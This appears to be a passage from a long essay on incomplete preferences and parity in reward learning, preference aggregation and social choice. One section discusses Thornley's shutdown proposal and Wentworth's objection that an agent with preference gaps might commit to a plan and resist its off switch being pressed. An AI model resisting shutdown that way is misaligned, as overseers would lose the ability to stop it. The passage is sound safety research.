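The probability of a label is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all four labels. A and B reflect how readily the expert gives the last two answers, and γ (gamma) sets how strongly she responds to conflict. Drago and colleagues require A to be positive, B to be zero or negative, and γ to exceed a minimum that depends on the number of objectives. These limits make the appropriate label the most likely in extreme cases, such as when one option is far better on every objective.

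Take the patient choosing between an operation and drugs, with her earlier scores for relief and ease. If γ is 0.5, A is 1 and B is 0, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Comparison | Difference in relief | Difference in ease | Operation better | Drugs better | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original drugs** | +3 | −3 | 8% | 8% | 21% | 64% |
| **Drugs slightly easier** | +3 | −3.5 | 5% | 9% | 18% | 68% |
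| **Drugs much easier** | +3 | −5 | 2% | 12% | 12% | 74% |
| **Operation better on both** | +3 | +3 | 84% | 0% | 11% | 4% |

Drago and colleagues' model passes the small-improvement test, since "incomparable" remains the most likely answer when the drugs become slightly easier. But "incomparable" becomes more likely when the drugs become much easier, even though the much easier drugs were better overall under both weightings in Wang's repair. This happens because the bigger advantage in ease increases the conflict between the model's objectives. With these settings, the advantage would have to be far larger before "drugs better" became the most likely answer. The model's "incomparable" label therefore means that the criteria conflict, which can happen even when one option is better all things considered.

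Drago and colleagues prove that the labels determine the sum of an expert's objectives but not each objective separately. With two objectives, the labels cannot show which is which or how large the conflict is. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the labels equally well. Fitting is also harder than for an ordinary reward model, because the algorithm can settle on a poor solution. The paper illustrates the theory with a small grid world and does not test it on people.

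#### Pooling the answers of many people

Drago and colleagues assume that all the labels come from one expert. They note that objectives play "the role of the annotators" in their model, and that being better on every objective corresponds to unanimity. Their formula is not suited to labels pooled from many people, though this analogy could tempt a developer to use it that way.

Suppose half of a group firmly prefer the operation and the other half firmly prefer the drugs. To fit this even split, the model must set S to 0, so both preference labels score 0. "Indifferent" scores A, which must be positive. Each preference therefore has a probability below one third, and the model predicts that more than a third of the answers will be "indifferent" or "incomparable", although nobody gave either answer.

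Collecting more labels would not correct this. Drago and colleagues show that if the answers come from outside their family of models, their error bound includes a term that does not shrink as the dataset grows. A developer could drop the limits on A and B so that both labels became very unlikely. The even split would then look like random choices by one expert who valued the two treatments equally, as it would in an ordinary reward model.

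If some people in the group are torn and others are firm, the fitted objectives may describe none of them. It would be safer to fit the model to each person separately, or to groups that developers have good reason to treat as alike, but each fit would have fewer labels.

### Parity can look like any of these patterns

Suppose a survey is large enough to measure μ, τ and α accurately. Options on a par could still produce very different results, and each of those results could also arise without parity:

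| μ, τ, α | With parity | Without parity |
|---|---|---|
| **0, 1, 0** | Half settle on A and half on B, and each could have chosen the other | Two groups hold firm, opposed views |
| **0, 0, 0** | Everyone accepts both and picks afresh each time | Everyone guesses or answers carelessly |
| **0, 0, 1** | Everyone accepts both and abstains | Everyone lacks the information to decide |
| **1, 0, 0** | Everyone happens to settle on A | A is plainly better |

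Saravanan and colleagues warn that persistent disagreement may come from stable differences in how people understand a task, and that someone who abstains does not necessarily find the options incomparable.

The suggested rule could therefore mishandle options on a par. If everyone abstains because both patients are acceptable, asking for more information will not help. If everyone makes a fresh choice each time, the rule treats the changes in their answers as noise around a common preference that does not exist.

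Treating parity as noise could also affect how much control a machine leaves to its user. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a machine that learns what a person wants from her choices and can either act or let her decide. They prove that if she has to choose between options she finds incomparable, she will appear irrational to the machine, because she may pick at random and later reverse her choice. Earlier work on the same problem found that a machine has less reason to defer to someone it knows to be irrational if it is also too certain about what she wants. So a machine that misread her reversals as noise might become less likely to let her decide in the cases where Chang wants it to stop and ask.

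### Would the opposite answer be a mistake?

The obvious way to find out whether two options are on a par for someone is to ask her whether the opposite preference would have been a mistake.

In 2008, the psychologists Goodwin and Darley asked people a similar question about morality to find out whether ordinary people regard it as objective. According to *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism*, after a participant affirmed a moral statement, the researchers said that another participant had denied it. One of the available answers was "The other person is surely mistaken." *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, which defines objective moral facts as ones that would hold whatever anyone thought about them, lists more than a dozen studies on the subject. The question does not seem to require philosophical training, since Wainryb and colleagues presented moral disagreements to children between five and nine.

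*Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* objects that answering "surely mistaken" does not show a belief in objective morality. A cultural relativist thinks an action is right if the dominant view in her culture is that it is right, so when two people from the same culture disagree, she would also have to say that one of them is mistaken. This is a serious problem for Goodwin and Darley's purpose, but a smaller one for detecting parity, because a relativist who thinks the opposite answer is mistaken does not regard both answers as permissible, whatever she thinks makes it mistaken.

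A bigger problem for detecting parity is that the question is about another person. The sister who likes coffee can accept her brother's preference for tea, even though preferring tea would be a mistake for her. A survey should therefore ask about the respondent's own choice, for example: "You chose patient A. Given what matters to you here, would it have been a mistake to prefer patient B?"

The word "surely" also brings in the separate matter of certainty. *How to Measure Moral Realism* points out that someone can be uncertain whether an action is right even when there is an objective answer. A respondent who thinks B would have been a mistake, but isn't confident, might avoid an answer that contains "surely".

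Some people may also not think in terms of mistakes. In the first stage of Goodwin and Darley's two experiments, before they raised any disagreement, 62% and 47% of the responses went to options that *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism* interprets as non-cognitivist. Non-cognitivists hold that moral statements express attitudes and are not true or false. Someone with this view might say that no moral preference is a mistake, even one she strongly opposes. Asking her whether she could *reasonably* have preferred B may come closer to what the researcher wants to know.

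Suppose 100 people split evenly between the two patients and give the same answers when asked again, so τ is 1. Eighty of them then say that preferring the other patient would not have been a mistake. Of the remaining 20, 15 insist on A and 5 insist on B. Choosing A would therefore override 5 people who consider it a mistake, and choosing B would override 15. The forced choices alone would have suggested 50 in either case.

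Researchers still need to use the small-improvement test alongside the question, because someone who finds the patients exactly equal may also say that choosing either would be fine. They should also ask the question of people who all gave the same answer, since some of them may still consider the patients on a par.

Respondents to a poll about which answers are reasonable can also be wrong about what is permissible. If someone politely allows that Talentlessi could have been more creative than Mozart, that does not show that the two are on a par.

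## Incomplete preferences modelled as a committee of subagents

Developers who pool many people's answers can mistake a dispute between people for parity within one evaluator. Some researchers describe a single AI agent whose preferences have gaps as a committee whose members disagree, which may be the opposite mistake. Whether this description is right matters for safety because others want to leave gaps in an AI system's preferences on purpose, so that it has no reason to resist being switched off.

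### An agent that stays where it is

Many arguments in AI theory hold that an agent must either maximise a utility function, which gives every outcome a single number, or waste resources. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) gives a counterexample. An agent likes pizza with both pepperoni and mushrooms best, and plain cheese least. It won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. The agent is not indifferent between the two, because an indifferent agent would swap back and forth for free. Nobody can exploit it either, because its preferences contain no cycles.

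Wentworth compares this agent to a committee of two. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and either can veto a change. Both accept adding a missing topping, but one always vetoes swapping one topping for the other. According to Wentworth, such a committee can represent any consistent preferences over a finite number of options. The minimum number of members needed is called the "order dimension" of the preferences, which is two in the pizza example.

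The committee's preferences are the intersection of its members' orderings. Every partial ordering is the intersection of some set of complete ones, so some committee always fits, whether or not the agent contains anything like one. Different committees can also fit the same incomplete preferences, just as two populations with different rankings of three responses could produce identical pairwise comparisons. The members of a real committee would hold one particular set of orderings, but for a single agent the modeller has to choose the set.

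Wentworth's main example is a financial market, where the subagents are actual traders. The market's behaviour depends on how wealth is spread among them, and they never spontaneously redistribute it. He also bets that a complete scan of a human brain would reveal something closer to several negotiating optimisers than to one. That may be right, but showing it would take evidence about brains, not just gaps in a person's preferences.

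The veto is a further assumption. If Australia and South Africa are on a par for a woman who holds a ticket to one, she can swap it for a ticket to the other without making a mistake, but Wentworth's committee would always refuse the swap.

### A deal over pizza

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, reject the earlier conclusion. They credit their change of mind to Nate Soares, whose *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023) retells an earlier argument between him and Wentworth. Soares objected that the members of a committee would make contracts with one another, and that these contracts would fill the gaps in the committee's preferences.

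In their example, John and David have to share a pizza and value the toppings as follows:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| **Sausage** | 4 | 4 |
| **Pepperoni** | 2 | 3 |
| **Mushroom** | 1 | 2 |
| **Anchovy** | 3 | 1 |
| **Cheese** | 0 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John would veto trading mushroom for anchovy, and David would veto trading anchovy for pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell propose that each man give up that veto before any offers arrive.

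Suppose that on half of all evenings the two have mushroom and get an offer of anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and get an offer of pepperoni. With these invented frequencies, the deal has the following effect:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vetoes kept** | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| **Vetoes given up** | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 2.0 |

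Both men gain, and together they now rank every topping: sausage > pepperoni > anchovy > mushroom > cheese.

The deal can fail if the offers are uneven. If only 25% of evenings start with mushroom and 75% with anchovy, giving up both vetoes would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25, so he would refuse. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise the contract. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability q. The averages are then

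David: 3 − 0.75q

John: 1 + 1.5q

Without a deal, David gets 2.5 and John 1.25, so both gain if q is between 1/6 and 2/3. Wentworth and Lorell would choose q = 1/3, which keeps the share of anchovy evenings at 75%, replaces mushroom with pepperoni and gives each man an extra 0.25. David would do better with a lower q and John with a higher one. Wentworth and Lorell accept that in more complex cases the members still have to bargain over the terms and could fail to agree.

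They conclude that a system will tend to fill the gaps in its preferences if it prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. The small-improvement test is used to detect this pattern, with Australia as A, Australia with $100 as B, and South Africa as C. If their argument applied to a single evaluator, parity would be unstable.

### Whether permissible orderings can bargain

Now suppose one woman eats all the pizzas, and that both David's and John's ways of valuing them are permissible for her. Most steps in the deal rely on something she lacks:

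| Step | John and David | One woman with both orderings |
|---|---|---|
| **Veto** | Each blocks a swap that would make him worse off | She may accept the swap or refuse it |
| **Giving up a veto** | John puts up with anchovy on some evenings in return for pepperoni on others | She eats every pizza, so there is nobody to repay |
| **Terms** | Each refuses any q that leaves him worse off than no deal | She may choose any q from 0 to 1 |
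| **Honesty** | Each can exaggerate his dislikes to get better terms | She has nobody to mislead |
| **Enforcement** | John is tempted to use his veto after all when the anchovy arrives | She can change her mind without breaking a promise to anyone |

Part of the argument still applies to her. If she can foresee the offers, refusing every swap would be a mistake, because the plan with q = 1/3 scores higher on both orderings (2.75 to 2.5 on one and 1.5 to 1.25 on the other). Showing this requires only comparing the two plans on each ordering, not bargaining.

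The two cases differ when q = 1. David's average would fall to 2.25 and John's would rise to 2.5. David can refuse, because he would lose so that John could gain. For the woman, this plan is better than no swaps on one permissible ordering and worse on the other, so she may adopt it.

Permissible orderings can't bargain the way John and David can, because an ordering is a way of ranking pizzas and doesn't get a better or worse meal. The closest thing to a second party inside one person is perhaps her future self, who may have to live with a choice she makes now. But a future self is a person at a later time, not an ordering, and might hold either ordering.

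In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, one reader describes a case in which committee members could not make the deal even if they were real people. John and David each prefer to live, so they have no joint preference between only John surviving and only David surviving. Neither would agree to die in exchange for better terms later, because he would not be there to receive them. Another reader cites the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, an economics result on why people with private information cannot always reach an efficient trade. Both objections concern separate people and do not explain why one person's preferences might remain incomplete.

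### Whether the gaps must close

Thornley has a practical reason to defend incomplete preferences, because *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proposes training AI agents to have them. Such an agent would have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, so it would have no reason to spend resources on controlling its off switch. This safeguard could disappear if agents tend to fill the gaps in their preferences.

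Thornley (2023) had already argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that, contrary to a common claim, no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if the agent could have followed another that is better by its own standards. In his reply to Wentworth and Lorell, Thornley accepts that a short-sighted agent with vetoes will miss gains. Suppose a traveller has a ticket to Australia, can swap it for one to South Africa, and can then swap that for a ticket to Australia plus $100. If she refuses every swap between continents, she keeps her original ticket and misses out on the $100.

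Thornley suggests a different rule, which he calls Caprice. The agent rules out any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on all its utility functions and better on at least one. It then picks arbitrarily among the sequences that remain. The traveller could end up in South Africa, or in Australia with the $100, but not in Australia without it. She avoids the loss and still has no preference between the two destinations.

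Thornley adds that an agent that can't foresee the later offer won't know what it missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change. A designer who could foresee the offer might fill the gaps in the agent's preferences in advance, but could also leave them.

Wentworth answered that real agents rarely know which trades they will get. Thornley replied that an agent can treat an uncertain offer as a gamble and compare it with keeping what it has. For example, if the traveller gives up Australia for South Africa, she might have a 50% chance of then swapping South Africa for Australia with $100. Thornley thinks the agent may still have no preference between the gamble and what it has.

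Another commenter objected that keeping the ticket is still a mistake, because the gamble never leads to something she ranks lower and may lead to something she ranks higher. Thornley showed that this principle makes preferences go round in a circle. With each gamble settled by a coin toss, and a minus sign for a trip that costs her $100 more, it requires the following:

- South Africa is better than a gamble between South Africa− and Australia+.
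- That gamble is better than Australia.
- Australia is better than a gamble between Australia− and South Africa+.
- That gamble is better than South Africa.

This seems a decisive reason to reject the principle in its general form, but the right rule for gambles remains in dispute. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, discuss cases called Opaque Sweetening. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two sealed envelopes holds the ticket to Australia and which holds the ticket to South Africa, and someone adds $100 to the left one. However the coin lands, the traveller has no preference between the envelopes' contents, even with the $100. Statewise Maximality therefore permits her not to prefer the left envelope. Stochastic Dominance requires her to prefer it, because it offers the same chance of each continent plus $100. Francis and Gustafsson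 argue for Stochastic Dominance. Two siblings who disagreed about the continents would also both want the left envelope, so a person or a group can have a clear choice without settling which continent is better.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a formal version of Thornley's defence. His rule lets an agent follow any acceptable plan unless another acceptable plan was strictly better when the agent faced an earlier choice. He proves that such an agent neither accepts a sure loss nor passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The rule never requires the agent to choose against its preferences.

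Petersen also considers whether repeated choices would gradually make an agent behave as if its preferences were complete. He argues that they would not if the agent knows what choices lie ahead. Once a hungry and thirsty mule has set off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay to water. If the agent doesn't know what choices are coming, some gaps in its preferences can close in practice. Suppose the traveller turns down South Africa with $100 to keep her ticket to Australia, and is then unexpectedly offered South Africa without the money. Under Petersen's rule she must refuse, because she has already turned down something better. But she can still choose freely between the best available trip to each continent. Petersen proves that at least one option of each such kind stays open, assuming transitive preferences and no chance events.

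Wentworth still objected that an agent could pick a plan at random and then act as if its preferences were complete from then on. If the plan involved keeping the off switch unpressed, the agent might resist anyone who tried to press it. Petersen answered that his rule is only one part of Thornley's proposal and that other parts are meant to prevent this, but he had not yet worked out how the parts would behave together.

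The same exchange includes the clearest statement of the disagreement about subagents. Petersen says that building a group out of several agents is different from building one agent with incomplete preferences. Wentworth expects that if subagents would trade, a single agent with the same gaps in its preferences would commit itself to acting the same way, but he says he has never worked through the maths. The pizza example suggests that Wentworth is only partly right. The woman has reason to adopt plans that are better on both orderings, but no reason to stay within terms that David and John would both accept.

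None of this shows that an AI agent would keep its gaps. Thornley concedes, as a serious limitation, that an agent may have no objection to filling them, since it would already find whatever it then chose acceptable. He developed the proposal further in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), where agents have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, a post from May 2026, argues that an agent can avoid exploitation without preferences over every state of the world. It cites a rule that, like Thornley's and Petersen's, takes past choices into account. The post suggests that researchers should ask instead which agents are easier to train and which ones companies will want to deploy. Those questions will probably matter more in practice, because a trained agent may have gaps or lack them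 for reasons unrelated to exploitation.

### Persons and groups under one logic

The philosopher Isaac Levi gave a more general reason to treat persons and groups alike. In *Conflict and Social Agency* (1982), he argued that a group, like a person, can be an agent and can act while its values are still in conflict. *Hard Choices* (1986) develops this idea. A person may have to act before she has settled which of her values should prevail, but she can still choose rationally, roughly by taking an option that is best on some ranking she has not ruled out. On this view, it would be odd to require a complete ranking of a committee when we don't require one of a single person.

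Suppose a hospital must choose an admission rule today and its values conflict. If every ranking places one rule below another, the hospital should not choose the lower one, whether the conflict began among ten committee members or in one director's mind. In neither case should it treat the conflict as a tie. This is the best argument for applying the same logic to both, because it does not assume that the director's mind contains actual subagents.

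In *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers*, Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish (1989) consider two Bayesian agents, meaning that each has one set of probabilities and one set of utilities and maximises expected utility. They prove that if the two differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, there is generally no third Bayesian agent that could serve as a compromise by respecting every strict preference the two share.

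For example, suppose the siblings are considering a tour that goes on safari if the weather is dry and to a museum if it rains. Both value the safari at 1 and staying at home at 0. She values the museum at 0.1 and thinks the chance of rain is 10%, while he values it at 0.9 and thinks the chance of rain is 90%. The alternative is a raffle that gives them an 84% chance of the safari and otherwise leaves them at home.

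| | Chance of rain | Value of museum | Value of tour | Value of raffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sister** | 10% | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| **Brother** | 90% | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| **Planner who splits the difference** | 50% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Both siblings prefer the tour, but the planner chooses the raffle. To respect all their shared preferences, the planner would have to use a weighted sum of their expected utilities. With equal weights, the brother's opinion of the museum would count nine times as much as his sister's in the rain, because he thinks rain is nine times as likely as she does. The museum would then be worth 0.82 in the rain and 0.18 on a dry day, and a planner with a single value for the museum can't match both.

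This result also limits Wentworth and Lorell's claim that a committee will turn into a single utility maximiser. They acknowledge assuming that the members have the same beliefs about future offers. If John and David disagreed about the offers as well as the toppings, generally only John's own set of beliefs and utilities, or David's, would preserve everything they agreed on.

The same mathematics applies to one person. Nau (2006), in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, starts with standard axioms for expected utility and drops the requirement that preferences be complete. The result is a set of expected utilities in which an outcome's value may depend on the circumstances, as the museum's value depends on the weather. At least one member must be an ordinary pair of probabilities and utilities, but Nau needs a stronger axiom to ensure that the set can consist only of such pairs.

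Now suppose the sister is travelling alone and considers both pairs of beliefs and values in the table permissible for herself. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish's theorem still applies. If she compromises between the two views, she may choose the raffle even though both favour the tour. She can avoid this by adopting either view in full. But if the siblings travel together and adopt her view, she becomes a dictator over her brother. The theorem shows that adopting either view preserves the preferences common to both, but not that she has the authority to impose hers.

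If the siblings follow the sister's view this year, her brother could also reasonably ask to decide next year, while a woman choosing between two permissible views of her own owes nothing to the view she doesn't follow. A second brother who agreed with the first might add weight to that side, but a second copy of a permissible view would not. Even if Levi's claim is correct about which choices are rational, it does not settle these questions of compensation, weight and consent.

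A defender of the shared logic could reply that one person's conflict is often about other people. A mother may think it equally defensible to leave her house to either of two children who both want it. The child who does not get the house may have a claim to other property, even though both orderings were in the mother's mind. This is a good reason not to treat every conflict within one evaluator as private. But the claim belongs to the child, and the same two orderings would give no one a claim if the mother were choosing between two ways of using the house herself.

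### A parliament for one person's moral doubts

Philosophers have also proposed committees to deal with moral uncertainty, a person's doubt about which moral theory is correct. In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), Nick Bostrom described a "moral parliament", an idea he had been working on with Toby Ord. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates trade support across issues and then vote, and the person follows the result.

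Suppose a woman is 60% confident in a theory that gives most weight to helping the poor and 40% confident in one that gives most weight to honesty. She must decide whether to donate her bonus and whether to tell a lie that would raise a little more money. Under the charity theory, donating the bonus is 10 points better than keeping it, and telling the lie is 1 point better than not telling it. Under the honesty theory, keeping the bonus to repay a debt is 1 point better than donating it, and not lying is 10 points better than lying.

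With 60% of the seats, the charity delegates would win both votes and have no reason to trade. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if each side's chance of winning a vote equalled its share of the seats. Without a trade, the charity side expects 0.6 × 11 = 6.6 and the honesty side 0.4 × 11 = 4.4. Both get 10 if each gives way on the issue it cares less about, so they trade, and the woman donates the bonus and tells the truth.

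Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2023), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, replace the debate with a formula from bargaining theory. For each option, the person takes each theory's gain over what would happen without agreement, raises it to the power of her confidence in that theory, and multiplies the results. She chooses the option with the highest product. They find this somewhat less prone to "fanaticism", in which a very unlikely theory determines the decision because the stakes would be enormous if it were true, but they tentatively prefer the rival approach of maximising expected moral value.

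These proposals assign weights to one person's rankings, whereas a set of permissible rankings has no weights. The weights make sense in the proposals because she is unsure which theory is correct and can be more confident in one than in another. Under parity, she may be certain that both rankings are permissible, so her confidence gives no basis for dividing seats between them.

The bargaining also has a different purpose from bargaining between people. The honesty theory does not benefit when the woman tells the truth. She gives it some influence because it might be correct and she wants to reduce the risk of doing something seriously wrong. If she later becomes certain the theory is false, she can take away its seats without treating anyone unfairly, whereas citizens keep their votes even when everyone else is certain they are wrong.

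## What the cases share, and what changes in aggregation and choice

In each of the seven cases, researchers had conflicting rankings or answers, interpreted the conflict, and applied a rule that suited their interpretation.

| Case | What the set contained | How researchers read it | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard choices** | Options that one person could rank either way | Parity, and later conflict between stakeholders | Stop and ask a human, or deliberate |
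| **Pluralistic alignment** | Answers from a sample of people | The range of reasonable answers | Cover as many viewpoints as possible |
| **Reward learning** | Comparisons by different people or different criteria | "Hidden context" in both cases | Borda count, a cautious quantile or maximin |
| **Jury learning** | One predicted rating per annotator | Each juror's view | Average rating or majority vote |
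| **Kidney allocation** | Forced choices, later with a coin flip | Differences between respondents, or indecision | One set of weights |
| **Repeated questions and abstentions** | Several kinds of answer about one pair | Noise, lasting disagreement or abstention | Average, personalise or ask for more |
| **Subagents** | One agent's incomplete preferences | A committee | Vetoes, then bargaining |

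The data seldom showed which other rankings a person could have held without making a mistake. A rule designed for disputes could therefore settle a question that one person was free to decide either way, and someone else could be overridden by a rule meant to protect that freedom.

### Two levels of preference

A fuller record would list the people, as an ordinary profile does, and give each person i her own set of permissible orderings, K_i. It makes sense to count people, but not the orderings within one person's set. A survey of forced choices reveals only one ordering from each set.

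Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing a restaurant. Option x is vegetarian and option y serves mostly steak. Ana doesn't eat meat, so by her own standards she would be making a mistake if she preferred y. Ben enjoys both kinds of food and could reasonably prefer either. When a booking app makes him pick one, he picks y. Their permissible sets are

K_Ana = {x > y}

K_Ben = {x > y, y > x}

The app receives one report in favor of each restaurant, so it would treat them as tied and might toss a coin, which would send Ana to the steakhouse half the time. If it distinguished disagreement between people from parity within one person, it would have a good reason to book x, because x is permissible to both Ana and Ben, while y is permissible only to Ben.

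Ben's report still has some value. He may have picked y at random, but he may also have been looking forward to a steak. A preference can be real even if the opposite preference would have been reasonable. If the app ignored his preference every week, Ben would lose out because he is easy to please, and he might learn to claim that he can't stand vegetables. Reports also matter when several options are permissible to everyone. Suppose Ana could also reasonably prefer either restaurant, and both she and Ben wanted steak. Booking the vegetarian restaurant would then be perverse. It seems best to use the permissible sets to narrow the options and the reports to choose among those that remain.

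### What everyone may prefer

The app's reasoning suggests a general rule: choose one option over another if everyone may prefer it. But applied to one pair at a time, the rule can be intransitive, even for a single person. Let her permissible set be

K = {y > z > x, z > x > y}

She may prefer x to y, because the ordering on the right ranks x higher, and y to z, because the ordering on the left ranks y higher. But she may not prefer x to z, since both orderings rank z higher.

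These are the two orderings of the holidays from the start, with x as Australia, z as Australia with a $100 bonus and y as South Africa. A system that carried out any swap the traveller may prefer could exchange z for y and then y for x, leaving her with the Australian trip but no bonus. Rabinowicz describes the same trades and explains them by supposing that the traveller has no settled disposition to choose between the continents and doesn't look ahead. He adds that a change of mind or circular preferences could produce the same trades, so an observer could not tell from the trades alone that her preferences had a gap.

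The rule works better when applied to all the options at once. An option counts as acceptable to a person if it ranks first in at least one of her permissible orderings of all the available options. In the example, y and z are acceptable and x is not. A group can then choose an option that is acceptable to all its members, if there is one.

Often no option is acceptable to everyone. If Ana's friend Carl must prefer y to x, no restaurant is acceptable to both of them, and the group needs a rule for settling disputes. It could choose the option acceptable to the most people, which resembles approval voting, where voters may support as many candidates as they like. Of the 100 people who split evenly between two patients, 80 would accept either, 15 insist on A and 5 insist on B, so A is acceptable to 95 people and B to 85. The rule counts people, as it should, rather than the orderings inside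 any one person's set.

### Theorems on combining incomplete preferences

Economists and computer scientists have proved several results about groups whose members have incomplete preferences. One starts from a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. He assumed that every individual, and society, ranks gambles by expected utility, and that society prefers one gamble to another whenever everyone does. He showed that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

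Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, gave each person a set of utility functions, U_i, instead of one. A person finds one gamble at least as good as another only if every function in her set agrees. They assume that society does the same with its own set, and that it finds a gamble at least as good whenever everyone does. Under a further technical condition, every utility function in society's set has the form

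u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + γ

Here u₁ is a function in the first person's set, u₂ is a function in the second person's set, and so on. The weights θ are zero or positive, and the constant γ doesn't affect the ranking.

The formula involves two kinds of decision. Choosing u_i is a decision within one person's set, and choosing θ_i is a decision about how much that person counts. Suppose Ana's utility is 1 for the vegetarian restaurant and 0 for the steakhouse, her weight is 1, and Ben's set contains that function and its reverse:

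| Function chosen for Ben | Ben's weight | Total for x | Total for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prefers x** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Prefers y** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Prefers y** | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The theorem allows all three rows. A forced choice would leave only the rows in which Ben prefers y, and with equal weights it would produce the same tie as in the app. If all of Ben's functions are kept and the weights are equal, x never ranks below y.

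The choice of weights cannot always be kept separate from the choice of utilities. In one of Danan and colleagues' examples, society's set includes a function that gives the first person a weight of 3/4 and the second person 1/4. Another function reverses the weights and also uses a different utility for the second person. Society respects everything on which the two agree, but how much the second person counts depends on which of her utilities society uses, which would be hard to defend to her. Adding a condition that links society's decisions across different possible populations separates the weights from the utilities, but society must then keep every utility in each person's set. Danan and colleagues leave open whether a weaker condition could keep the weights separate and still let society narrow those sets.

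They also allow for people whose complete rankings researchers know only in part, so someone who doubts that parity exists can still use the theorem by treating U_i as a list of guesses about one unknown function.

#### Vetoes and gaps

Another group of results extends Arrow's theorem, the best-known impossibility result about voting. Arrow considered rules that combine people's complete rankings of three or more options into a complete group ranking. He required unanimity, meaning that the group ranks a above b if everyone does, and independence, meaning that the group's ranking of a and b depends only on how people rank those two. He proved that any rule with both properties has a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's.

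Incomplete rankings, which let a group leave a and b unranked when its members disagree about them, offer only a partial way out, as Pini, Rossi and colleagues show in *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*. The Pareto rule, which ranks a above b only if everyone does, satisfies unanimity and independence and has no dictator. But it makes every member a "weak dictator", meaning that if she prefers a to b, the group never ranks b above a. More generally, they prove that any rule with unanimity and independence has at least one weak dictator if the group's ranking leaves no top options unranked against each other, or no bottom ones.

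In these results, each person has one ordering, which may have gaps, instead of a set of permissible orderings. If we replace Ben's set with its intersection, he has a gap between the restaurants. Under the Pareto rule, the group then leaves x and y unranked, as it would if Ben firmly preferred steak. Pini and colleagues' version of majority rule has the same effect. It ranks a above b only if the people who prefer a outnumber those who prefer b *and* those who find the two incomparable. Ana doesn't outnumber Ben, so his willingness to accept either restaurant counts against her preference.

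Pini and colleagues also identify conditions under which this majority rule gives a transitive ranking without weak dictators. One, adapted from Sen, requires that however people's gaps are filled, among any three options there is one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. This condition is most likely to hold when people have similar rankings and few gaps. It would usually fail in a population where many people find many options on a par.

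A gap may also exist only because a survey is unfinished. In *Computing possible and necessary winners from incomplete partially-ordered preferences*, Pini, Rossi and colleagues distinguish such gaps from incomparability between options that differ on several criteria.

#### When the group must rank everything

A reward model gives every output a score, so it cannot leave a pair unranked. Puppe and Tasnádi (2025), in *Aggregating Incomplete Lists*, likewise require a complete ranking for the group, because the group will eventually have to choose, but they allow gaps in individual rankings. Under these conditions, even a dictatorship can violate independence.

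To see why, suppose the dictator ranks a above c and has no view about b, and nobody else has a view about any of the three. The group's ranking must put b somewhere, say a > b > c. Now the dictator changes her mind and ranks c above a. Nobody's view about a and b, or about b and c, has changed, so independence keeps a above b and b above c. The group must therefore still rank a above c, against the dictator's wishes. Placing b elsewhere leads to similar contradictions.

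Puppe and Tasnádi prove that, with at least three options and a sufficiently wide range of possible rankings, no rule can satisfy unanimity, independence and a third condition. The third condition is that if the group already ranks a above b, and someone who had no view comes to agree, the group doesn't reverse its ranking. This is hard to object to, so a developer who wants a complete ranking will usually have to give up independence. Borda count, which ordinary reward models implement, already violates independence.

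A more hopeful result applies when the options lie on a line, such as from strict to lenient moderation, and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. If the gaps in everyone's rankings can be filled to fit this pattern, and the number of voters is odd, majority voting on the completed rankings gives a complete and transitive result. But different ways of filling the gaps can produce different winners, so the developer who fills them is again making a choice within other people's permissible sets.

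### A compromise that comes second every time

Keeping the levels apart also changes which options are worth choosing. Suppose three siblings are planning a joint holiday. Option x is Australia, y is South Africa and m is Portugal. Two sisters hold the utilities U1 and their brother holds U2, on a scale that we can assume means the same for all three:

| Option | U1 | U2 | Total for two sisters and a brother | Lowest value |
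|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Australia (x)** | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| **Portugal (m)** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| **South Africa (y)** | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| **Fair coin between x and y** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Australia has the highest total. If the siblings must pick one of the three trips, maximin selects Portugal, because nobody gets less than 0.4. Flipping a fair coin between Australia and South Africa gives each sibling an expected 0.5, although someone will end up with 0. There is a serious argument for each of these choices, and the siblings may reasonably disagree about which is fairest.

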